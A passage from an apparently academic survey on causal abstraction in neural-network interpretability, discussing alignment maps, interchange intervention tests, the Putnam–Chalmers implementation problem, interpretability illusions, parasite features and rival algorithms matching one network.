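The first two rows are the clearest evidence for testing the remainder. With the unmapped food supply, CAE was near 0 without the remainder test and near 1 with it. The ten larger systems add less support, because only two of them, a logic circuit and a gene network, have an unmapped remainder to test. In the experiment with the unreachable value, the remainder test sometimes pushed the correct version into unusual states and raised its error, which made the faulty version harder to tell from the correct one.

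IIA misses the first two faults because it never changes the remainder. It misses the third because it compares only outputs. In that experiment, the system doubles its input x to get m and then adds 3, while the false algorithm triples x, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. Both output 2x + 3, and they still agree after any swap of the intermediate value. CAE detects the fault because its fixed translation requires m to equal the algorithm's intermediate value. If the translation multiplied m by 1.5, the "false" algorithm would match exactly. Measuring CAE, unlike measuring IIA, therefore requires choosing a translation rule in advance.

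The last two results for IIA are the opposite of what a standard swap should give. A standard swap inserts only values that some input produces, so it should have missed the fault at the unreachable value. It should have caught the omitted link, because swapping the intermediate value changes the system's output but not the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues may have implemented IIA differently from other teams, so these two results are weak evidence about the usual test.

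About 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect the false description in most of the systems, but the number needed depends on how often the description is wrong. To measure this effect, the team used a compiler that turns a short program into the exact weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiled networks ranked the numbers in a list. A false description was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens one time in five for a list of five and one time in fifteen for a list of fifteen. The number of interventions needed to detect the error with 95 per cent reliability grew in proportion to the length of the list, roughly as the team had calculated.

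Méloux and colleagues conclude that the rarity of a fault determines how much testing it takes to detect it, regardless of the network's depth or width. The pair network has only thirteen variables, but its fault affects just one in 199 of the swaps in which both pairs end up different. Thirty random swaps of that kind have about a 14 per cent chance of including a failure, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 600.

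## Which translations between network and algorithm should count

Any score for how well an algorithm matches a network depends on the alignment map used to re-describe the network's state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches only rotations and reflections, but the definition of abstraction-under-translation allows any invertible function. With that much freedom, nearly every algorithm for a task matches nearly every network that solves it. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what makes a physical object carry out a computation.

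### Rocks and walls as computers

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical state twice. Call its states during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. Let "a" mean being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let "b" mean being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, matching the automaton's A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Grouping the states differently would make the rock match a different automaton.

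In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address that first appeared in 1990, Searle (2002) claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation that included causal relations between states could probably block this conclusion, but he thought a deeper problem would remain, because a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone who assigns it that role.

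Chalmers looked for the tighter definition. Putnam's construction covers only what did happen, but an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a state that belongs to neither group. And if the automaton has states that it never entered during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

He then tested how much of Putnam's argument could be repaired. He considered an object with two parts. One is a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which stays in whichever of its many positions someone chooses. Such an object implements every automaton that takes no input, even if its rules must hold in circumstances that never arise, because other dial positions can stand for the states that the actual run missed.

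Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because the next state also depends on the input. But Chalmers found that an object implements any such automaton if it has a dial, gives the right outputs and keeps a record of every input it has received. For example, suppose a machine works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. By this definition, a machine that outputs zero without testing the number implements the prime tester if it also has a dial and a record of its inputs. The record differs for every history of inputs, so one can define each state of the prime tester as the set of records that would have led to it.

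Chalmers called this result counterintuitive and attributed it to automata whose states have no parts. In his replacement, the combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, each with its own rule. To implement one, an object needs a separate physical region for each component, and the components must be able to vary independently. Few objects meet this condition for a complex automaton. But Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, pointed out that theories like this one, which prevent every object from implementing every computation, still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.

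Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of neurons, much as Chalmers requires separate regions. Alignment maps let every new coordinate depend on every neuron in a layer. Trained networks usually need this flexibility, but it removes the requirement that had kept the rock and the wall from counting as implementations.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much this concession allows. Any algorithm for a task is an exact abstraction of a network, under some alignment map and for all interchange interventions, if five conditions hold:

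1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a list, even an endless one. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has a neuron to spare.
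5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first gives every state the network can reach new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole state on its own, so any variable can be read from any coordinate. It then pairs each combination of coordinates that a swap could create with an unused state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires.

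For example, suppose a network receives two digits, a and b, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if they are equal. Its two hidden neurons have a different joint state for each of the four inputs. We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4 and give the hidden state for input n the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate is mapped to the algorithm's only variable, and the second is left unmapped. If we copy the first coordinate from input 1 (the source) into the state for input 4 (the base), we get (1, 4). No input produces this pair, so we may assign it to any hidden state that has not yet been given coordinates.

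Two algorithms might describe this network. The first stores a and later compares it with b. The second stores whether the digits are equal and then outputs that value. The table shows what the network should output under each algorithm after three of the twelve possible swaps.

| Source | Base | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm that stores a | Algorithm that stores whether a equals b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
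| 00 | 11 | (1, 4) | no | yes |
| 01 | 11 | (2, 4) | no | no |
| 01 | 10 | (2, 3) | yes | no |

We pair (1, 4) with a hidden state from which the network outputs no to match the first algorithm, and with one from which it outputs yes to match the second. Both maps give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent on the same network. There are always enough unused hidden states, because the two neurons can take any real values and only twelve combinations need a state. The proof requires countable inputs because even an infinite list of inputs leaves nearly all the points of a continuous space unused.

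A map of this kind is a table of correct answers, and filling it in requires running the algorithm first. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. It is much like Chalmers's record of inputs, since both constructions use a complete memory of the input in place of whatever variable the algorithm needs.

The theorem doesn't cover every network. If a network discards information, some algorithms can't be mapped onto it, however complicated the map. The hand-built network for the pair task breaks the theorem's second condition, because all its hidden neurons are zero whenever both pairs match. Suppose an algorithm stores the first object, and the base is 1, 1, 1, 1. If the source is 0, 0, 1, 1, the swap puts a 0 beside the base's second object, a 1, so the algorithm answers no. If the source is 1, 1, 1, 1, nothing changes and it answers yes. Both sources leave the network's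 hidden layers in the same state, so no map can make the network give both answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider their conditions reasonable for many real networks. They prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives every input a different hidden state if its numbers have unlimited precision, and they found no two inputs with the same hidden state in the small networks they tested. But unlimited precision is a large idealisation. Two states may differ only in the fifteenth decimal place, and nobody could use a map that relied on such differences.

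### What a search can find

Proving that a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for maps by training. They replaced the orthogonal matrix in DAS with a reversible network, a neural network built so that it can always be run backwards. With more layers, it can represent more complicated maps.

They began with the pair task and a three-layer network that answered over 99 per cent of the questions correctly. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the pair-equality algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, much as it had in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, both for this algorithm and for the one that stores only whether the first pair matches. The orthogonal maps had seemed to show where in the network the two comparisons were available, but that pattern disappeared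 with stronger maps.

In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for pair equality.

The algorithm that stores the first object scored near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states did preserve the first object, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to use this information. If so, the failure reflects the limits of the search and does not count against the theorem. A low score would then be hard to interpret without knowing how powerful a map the search could have found.

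The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it outputs the name missing from the second sentence. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet IIA was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size with non-linear maps applied to the middle layer. It was lower for the two small models after full training, perhaps because their internal states had become too alike for the map to separate.

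A model that cannot do the task without a swap can do it perfectly with one because the coordinates assigned to the variable can depend on the whole input, as they do in the theorem's construction. Even if base and source have their names in the same order, the swap moves the network to a new state, and the search can select one that yields the right name, so any swap can also correct the model's errors.

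### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to ban non-linear maps, as DAS does. The ban rests on the linear representation hypothesis, that a network encodes each variable along one or a few directions in its activation space. If that is true, linear maps are enough to find every variable.

One reason to expect linear encoding is that each layer works from weighted sums of its inputs, so it can directly read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite many studies that used linear maps to locate variables in tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall, game playing and judging sentiment. These studies did locate variables, but they assumed linear encoding from the start, so they could not have found any other kind.

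Pythia's training history provides some independent support. The model with 410 million weights began to do the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training, whereas IIA for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this result intuitively compelling but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument. But IIA for linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

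A good restriction should also correctly classify the circuit with the idle variable, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call M*. A translation that sets B₂ according to whether D₁ and D₂ are equal maps M* to the pair-equality algorithm. But many people would deny that M* runs that algorithm, since its output copies D₂ and never uses the first comparison, D₁.

Linear maps reject M*, and the proof is short. Let D₁ and D₂ be neurons that hold 0 or 1, and let the output be yes if D₂ exceeds ½. After a linear map swaps B₁, the value of D₂ is the sum of an amount from the source and an amount from the base. Let p₁ be the amount from a source whose first pair matches and p₀ the amount from one whose first pair differs. Let q₁ and q₀ be the amounts from bases whose second pair matches or differs. The algorithm requires

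p₁ + q₁ > ½ and p₀ + q₀ > ½, but p₁ + q₀ < ½ and p₀ + q₁ < ½

Adding the first two inequalities gives a total above 1, but adding the last two gives the same total below 1, so no choice of amounts can satisfy them all. The argument applies to the last hidden layer of any network that reads a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum, which may partly explain why linear maps did badly in the late layers of networks trained on the pair task.

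The restriction also rejects cases it should probably accept. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, whose work Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, trained small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) to repeat lists of symbols. The networks represented each symbol as a direction and the symbol's position as the size of the activation along that direction. Suppose size 1 means first and size 0.1 means second. The list "A, A" then produces 1.1 along A's direction, and "A, B" produces 1 along A's and 0.1 along B's. No set of directions is reserved for the second symbol, so a linear map cannot isolate that symbol and swap it, although the network plainly stores it.

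It is uncertain how common such cases are in large language models. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. The same year, Sutter and colleagues considered the evidence against linearity strong and pointed to models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Geiger, Harding and Icard count such a circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, because a rotation can still isolate the plane in which it lies.

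For theory-like algorithms, a rule that admits only linear maps could also reject a network that represents the right quantities in different coordinates. Atmospheric equations usually describe wind by its eastward and northward components, but a network might store its speed and direction instead. A physicist would regard the difference as a choice of coordinates, but the conversion involves sines and cosines, so it isn't linear.

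The definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps between network and algorithm to be linear. Adding that requirement relies on the empirical claim that networks store information linearly, which may be true of some types of network and not others. The restricted test can't be used to check this claim because it assumes the claim is true. Some false matches also pass the test even when all maps are linear.

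### Demanding that the map work on new inputs

A table of correct answers can't give an answer for an input it doesn't contain, so one could accept only maps that still work on inputs that weren't used to find them. When Sutter and colleagues tried this on the name task, using different names in the training and test sentences, the non-linear map failed and IIA was low.

Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this reply. They argue that a map may handle unfamiliar cases well if it follows the network's own way of encoding information, but is otherwise unlikely to. On this view, linear maps are attractive because they seem more likely to generalise. Some research suggests that matches found with linear maps help to predict behaviour on new inputs.

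Separating training and test data in the usual way is not enough to decide which translations should count. Sutter and colleagues report scores only on test examples that were not used in the search for a map, including for untrained models. In the pair task the objects are lists of random numbers, so the test objects were almost certainly new as well. A map that reaches 80 per cent on new objects in an untrained network can't just have memorised its training examples, and may itself have learned to compare objects.

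M* passes this test too, because the translation into the pair-equality algorithm is a general rule that works for arrows as well as for shapes and faces, provided that D₁ and D₂ are correct for arrows. Requiring generalisation therefore rules out maps that store the answers but does not always rule out maps that compute them.

This reply also makes the verdict of causal abstraction depend on more than the network and the algorithm. The map in the theorem already covers every possible input, so there is no new input on which it could fail. A map can generalise, or fail to, only if someone has fitted it to some inputs and tried it on others, and the verdict then depends on the fitting method and the choice of inputs. Two researchers who made different choices could reach opposite conclusions about the same network and algorithm. They would also have to agree on which new inputs make a fair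 test. New names seem fair for the name task, but it is less obvious whether a model should also have to handle names in another alphabet. Reliabilists about simulation face the same question when they ask which new situations resemble the ones in a program's track record.

### Charging for complexity

In the small example with four inputs, the map needed a table with twelve entries. With n inputs and one variable, it needs n² − n entries, or 999,000 for a thousand sentences. A rotation stays the same size regardless of the number of inputs. If a map's complexity counted against a match, tables of answers would become too complicated to qualify as the number of inputs grew.

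The idea appeared earlier in research on probes, the classifiers used for decoding. A powerful probe may learn the variable on its own, so researchers proposed several safeguards. John Hewitt and Percy Liang checked how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels. Others plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, or measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled this debate, and alignment maps have revived it.

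Their own results suggest that one useful measure is the simplest map that reaches a given IIA. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, near-perfect IIA before training required a map with several layers. Late in training, maps with one or two layers were enough, and a linear map came close. Small networks trained on the pair task showed the same trend. Training had evidently made the algorithm's variable easier to reach. Detecting this change required comparing several maps and testing the untrained model as well as the trained one.

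The penalty handles M* less well because M*'s translation adds only one equality check. But the whole pair-equality algorithm consists of three such checks, so the map computes much of what it is supposed to find in the circuit. Comparing the map's complexity with the algorithm's would show this. The comparison is especially important for theory-like algorithms. If a map between a weather network and the humidity rule is complicated enough to apply the rule itself, a perfect score may reflect physics that the map has learned.

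A formal definition can include a penalty for complexity, but someone has to choose how to measure complexity. Number of layers, number of weights and program length may rank the same maps differently. For example, converting wind speed and direction into components takes one line of trigonometry, but a network built from weighted sums and ReLU functions needs many neurons to approximate it. Someone also has to choose how to weigh complexity against accuracy. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that they find no principled way to decide whether a linear map with an IIA of 90 per cent is better evidence than a two-layer map with an IIA of 100 per cent.

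### Accepting the result as a fact about control

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem may be good news. They compare it with results in control theory and artificial intelligence according to which any agent that performs a certain task well must have a corresponding internal structure. Researchers usually present those results as discoveries about agents. Similarly, the proof by Sutter and colleagues describes how to change a network's internal state so that its answers shift just as they would if someone had changed a variable of the algorithm. Each variable can be changed without disturbing the others. This kind of control led Geiger, Harding and Icard to lean towards treating the abstraction condition as sufficient for explaining a single behaviour.

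In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond (2022) defends a related position about the brain. He argues that computational explanations succeed because they help scientists build clear models of causal structure, and that we can understand how they do this without a theory of what computation really is. A researcher who agrees could use the pair-equality algorithm to steer a network without deciding whether the network "really" runs it.

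Geiger, Harding and Icard see a practical limit on unwanted matches, because the required changes may be too intricate for anyone to work out. They note that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding these changes and failed to extract them from multi-layered networks. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other two algorithms, the search found a nearly perfect map in all three layers of the trained network, so difficulty alone won't prevent unwanted matches.

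The control may also come from the map rather than the network. In the example with two digits, we had to run the algorithm to decide which hidden state to pair with (1, 4). The network only had to keep the inputs apart and have some state for each answer. The untrained Pythia models contributed no more than that, so a perfect score on them shows that someone with a good enough map can steer them, but doesn't show how they would treat names without intervention.

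Of the four replies, only this one leaves the definition unchanged, without adding conditions about how networks store information, how someone found the map or how much complexity is too much. But the definition then loses most of its power to tell algorithms apart. Putnam had a fallback claim that if any system with the right behaviour implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, then to say that a system implements it is only to say that the system behaves correctly. Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps comes close to this. A weather network that met the five conditions and always gave the same output as a numerical method would match that method and every other algorithm with that output equally well, so its users would learn nothing from the match that they did not already know from the forecasts.

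## False matches and rival algorithms

Restricting a search to rotations or other linear maps keeps it from storing a table of answers, but a high score can still be misleading. The search may join ordinarily unrelated parts of a network, and several algorithms may match the same network perfectly.

### Joining an unread direction to an inactive one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a search can create a match, using a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

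h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The number travels through h₃. Nothing reads h₁. The neuron h₂ is zero on every input, though any other value would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected if the network stores its input there. But a rotation can also use h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ as coordinates (apart from a constant factor). Swapping only the sum changes it to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. With h₃ still at 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output equals the source input for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 per cent for a coordinate made of two neurons that play no part in the copying.

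Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the name task, in which a text repeats one of two names and the model should supply the other. Wang and colleagues had already found that some of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running state to which every part of the model adds its output. A block of 3,072 neurons lies between the two sets of heads and, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task.

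Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) on both the block and the residual stream to look for one direction that holds the position of the names. A matrix compresses the block's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the rest of the model. The team could therefore remove the part of the learned direction that has no effect and swap what remained. For the residual stream, they removed the part that has no effect on three of the name-copying heads. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, with IIA in brackets. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

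| What they swapped | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Entire state | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have much the same effect. In the block, swapping one direction removes almost half of the model's preference, although swapping the entire block slightly strengthens it. Most of that direction's effect depends on a part that the rest of the model never uses. Overfitting to particular words can't explain this, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording. The team found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the block had learned.

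The same geometry may explain why a fact can be edited in layers that do not seem to store it. Hase and colleagues found this with ROME, a method that changes one of a model's weight matrices so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, such an edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention loses almost all its effect without the unread part. Being able to change an answer at some point in a network is therefore poor evidence that the network stores the answer there.

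### Are these matches illusions?

Makelov and colleagues call such matches interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the matches as facts about how networks represent information. A network's states usually vary partly in directions that its next step ignores, so even a direction that the network really uses may have a part that the next step ignores.

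Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h₃ in the copying network. The output stays the same when h₃ rises by twice as much as h₂ falls. One can therefore split the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use only the remainder for the swap from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject h₃ even though it carries the number.

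However, this result depends on the length of the remainder. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and the remainder is shorter. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov's code does rescale, and write that this makes the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The misleading direction through h₁ and h₂ also passes the rescaled check. The example can't show whether the check is good, because the copying network has only one output, and a swap along the single direction that the output reads always copies the source's output. Wu and colleagues are still right that an unread part of a direction is suspicious only if the effect disappears without it.

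Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in GPT-2's block had an IIA of 4.2 per cent, while the model got 91.6 per cent of the questions right, so by the usual measure DAS had failed to find anything. A large fall in log-odds can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three parts with this much influence would reverse the answer. That is a good reason to care about the effect, but anyone relying on IIA would have rejected the direction.

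Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to edit one fact at a time in GPT2-XL, and the swaps changed the model's answers. But they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction matches a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer.

The two teams agree on where GPT-2 handles the position of the names. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, IIA was about 11 per cent just before the relevant layer, 48 per cent at the output of its attention heads and 69 per cent after the layer. The layer's block of neurons contributed almost nothing.

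The remaining disagreement is partly about which coordinates to treat as real. Makelov and colleagues admit that rotating the copying network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the number. Wu and colleagues say the network can be seen as copying its input in two ways at once, much as x − x + x equals x. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which seem to do different jobs. They also expect nearly every block of neurons between two communicating parts to contain a misleading direction. All those blocks are unlikely to take part in the task, so at least some of the matches are probably false.

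### States that the network never reaches

The misleading swap in the copying network leaves its three neurons at 3, 2 and 1. No input produces this state, because h₂ is zero for every input. Satchel Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how often ordinary methods have this side effect. They compared the states a network reaches by itself with those it reaches after an intervention, using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural states.

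The distance was larger than the baseline for all three methods tested: DAS, sparse autoencoders, and moving a state along the average difference between two groups of inputs. This held even when the interventions changed the output as intended, so a high score does not mean that the network stayed in states that ordinary inputs produce.

An unfamiliar state can be harmless. In the copying network, h₁ = 3 never occurs together with h₃ = 1, but this does no damage because nothing reads h₁. h₂ = 2 is harmful because it opens a route to the output that the network never uses. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence along these lines. The size of a change isn't enough to tell them apart, since a large change in an unread direction does nothing, while a small one elsewhere may open an unused route.

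### Parasite features

Makelov's misleading directions combine a part that the network never reads with another that is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a misleading direction requires neither. The network may use both parts for its ordinary work, as long as the two parts do unrelated work.

A small example shows how such a match arises. Suppose an addition network has a coordinate D, which is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more and −1 otherwise, but the network never uses D to work out the sum. Another coordinate, S, is 0 on ordinary inputs. The answer rises by 10 if S exceeds 1 and falls by 10 if S drops below −1. Swapping D while holding S fixed has no effect. But a linear map may instead use D and S − D as its coordinates. Swapping D while holding S − D fixed also changes S, by the source's D minus the base's.

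Suppose the base is 27 + 64, where the last digits produce a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, where they don't. The swap lowers D from 1 to −1 and S from 0 to −2, so the answer falls from 91 to 81. An algorithm that stores the carry and adds it to the tens predicts the same change. If both sums carry, or neither does, S stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change, as the algorithm also predicts. Its predictions match the network's output on every swap, even though the network never uses its record of the carry.

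Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a match under three conditions:

1. A steering direction exists. The output goes one way when the state lies beyond a threshold T along this direction, and the other way when it lies beyond −T.
2. A discriminating direction exists. Inputs with the feature lie beyond some value D₀ along it, and inputs without the feature lie beyond −D₀.
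3. The two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each group.

The third condition is an inequality:

g/w > (m + T)/(2D₀)

Here m is the largest distance of any ordinary state from zero along the steering direction, g is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and a threshold, and w is the largest difference within a group along the discriminating direction. If the condition holds, the map can scale the swap so that it crosses the threshold exactly when it moves between groups.

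The proof also requires that the network's ordinary answers already agree with the algorithm's, because a swap within a group changes nothing. The conditions omit this requirement.

A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in D to S, so in the addition example S would move by only 1 and would not cross the threshold. Sutter and colleagues' theorem for rotations therefore requires the groups to lie further apart. Plain DAS is still exposed to this problem, though less than a search over all linear maps.

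Their experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the state, then applies a linear map to the first two coordinates. They first tested a false rule of English, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion weights, should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Yet they found a coordinate for the subject's gender that strongly affected the verb's number when swapped, even in sentences not used to train the map. The match can't be exact, since the model doesn't follow the rule without intervention. Because each sentence has several grammatical continuations, they measured the change in the odds between singular and plural verbs instead of counting correct answers.

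The richer map generally had more effect than a rotation in Pythia-1b and Qwen2-1.5b. In GPT2-Medium, the two had about the same effect, and at the best layer each raised the odds of the required verb roughly twelvefold. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT2-Medium had also found false matches, although no English speaker would expect a genuine match for this rule.

Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so they also tested the carry in two-digit addition, which the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had suggested as a plausible variable. Rotations had failed to find the carry in the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The richer map succeeded, with its best result in layer 20. Removing the two-dimensional subspace found with this map lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size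 left it at 99.12 per cent on average.

This suggests that the model hardly needs the subspace, though it may still make some use of it. The result of 98.8 per cent is slightly below the range for random subspaces, which Sutter and colleagues give as plus or minus 0.13 points. They also acknowledge that other parts of a language model can compensate for a missing one, so a small loss does not prove that the missing part was unused.

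In a more convincing experiment, they used the same record of the carry but trained maps to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. No sensible method of addition adds 3 because the last digits produced a carry. If the search does this well for nine false algorithms, its success with the tenth is no evidence for that algorithm. In Mayo's terms, the test was not severe, because the hypothesis would have passed even if it were false.

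The team also moved the model's state to points across the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In the gender and carry experiments, inputs with and without the feature separated along one diagonal, while the regions that produced different outputs separated along the other. All the ordinary inputs lay in an area where the output didn't change. For comparison, the team trained the same type of map on real subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural inputs already lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

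This pattern is a useful warning sign, but Sutter and colleagues do not formally define when two directions are independent. They suggest that either of two conditions should generally be enough: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one does not affect the decision that depends on the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition. A carry and the tens digit do not, since the carry helps determine the digit, so the case against that match depends on the model's internal behaviour. A parasite's directions also need not be at right angles. Even if the match for the carry is false, the model may represent the carry in some non-linear way that the search missed.

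### Several algorithms for one network

Even when a match has none of these faults, other algorithms may match the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a small network that computes exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. These six neurons form only 63 non-empty groups, so the paper tests every group against each variable of a proposed algorithm. It tries only two algorithms, and both match perfectly, each in several places in the network.

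They then worked in the other direction, starting from the network's parts, and found many smaller circuits that computed exclusive or without error when run alone. For each circuit, they found several consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. The searches used whole neurons, so a flexible alignment map cannot explain these results.

On one definition, two explanations are incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour by the same method but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second case seems less troubling, because a network may compute a variable in its first layer and pass it on to the second, in which case both locations are correct.

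Different algorithms can also match the same network. Suppose that a network for the pair task first stores all four objects, coded as 0 and 1, in separate neurons, and that later layers check whether the number of 1s is even. To test the pair-equality algorithm, we replace the values of the first two objects' neurons with their values from another input. The network always gives the predicted answer, because the algorithm gives the same answers as checking whether the number of 1s is even. If we group the neurons differently, the algorithm that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth also passes, so both algorithms get an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network.

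The two algorithms cannot make opposite predictions about the same intervention on this network, because both correctly predict its one output. Both are simplified versions of a more detailed algorithm that stores four objects and counts the 1s. They conflict only if someone makes a further claim, for example that the network compares the first two objects before doing anything else, or that it will treat triangles and squares the same way. A more detailed description that covers both algorithms is not enough to reconcile them, since the network itself is always such a description. The shared algorithm must also be simple enough to understand and pass its own test.

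*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) deals with the related problem of which interventions in a model correspond to a given action in the world. One requirement it discusses is that all interventions corresponding to the same action must produce the same distribution of results. By the same standard, two readings of a swap can both be correct if and only if they imply the same results.

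Sun and Toneva use a stricter standard, under which two descriptions are the same algorithm only if every network that fits one also fits the other. They set the level of detail in advance because their definition gives absurd results otherwise. By this standard, the two ways of pairing objects are different algorithms even though one network fits both, because the hand-built network that compares neighbouring objects fits only the first.

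Sun and Toneva tested whether internal states can reveal such differences. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. A score of 1 means that the comparison cannot distinguish two sets of networks. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test separates networks that implement different algorithms but have nearly identical outputs, at least when researchers have built them to implement those algorithms. It does not identify which algorithm each network implements.

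How much non-uniqueness matters also depends on what people want from an explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. Several explanations can do that equally well. Someone who wants to know whether a weather network follows a particular physical law also needs to rule out rival algorithms, because one could match the law on all past weather and depart from it in a warmer climate.

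### Checks beyond the score

The experiment with shifts of 1 to 9 suggests that the most useful check is to run the same search on algorithms known to be false. The proposed algorithm should do much better than these. Researchers already run searches on untrained networks, but this may not expose a parasite feature. Training gives a network directions that separate its inputs and directions that steer its output, and a search can join them even if they are unrelated.

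Testing a match on new inputs is necessary but not enough to rule out a false one. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make Llama 3.1's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. The map worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, making the required judgement 37 times as likely relative to the alternative. A false match can generalise well if the directions it joins are general features of the network.

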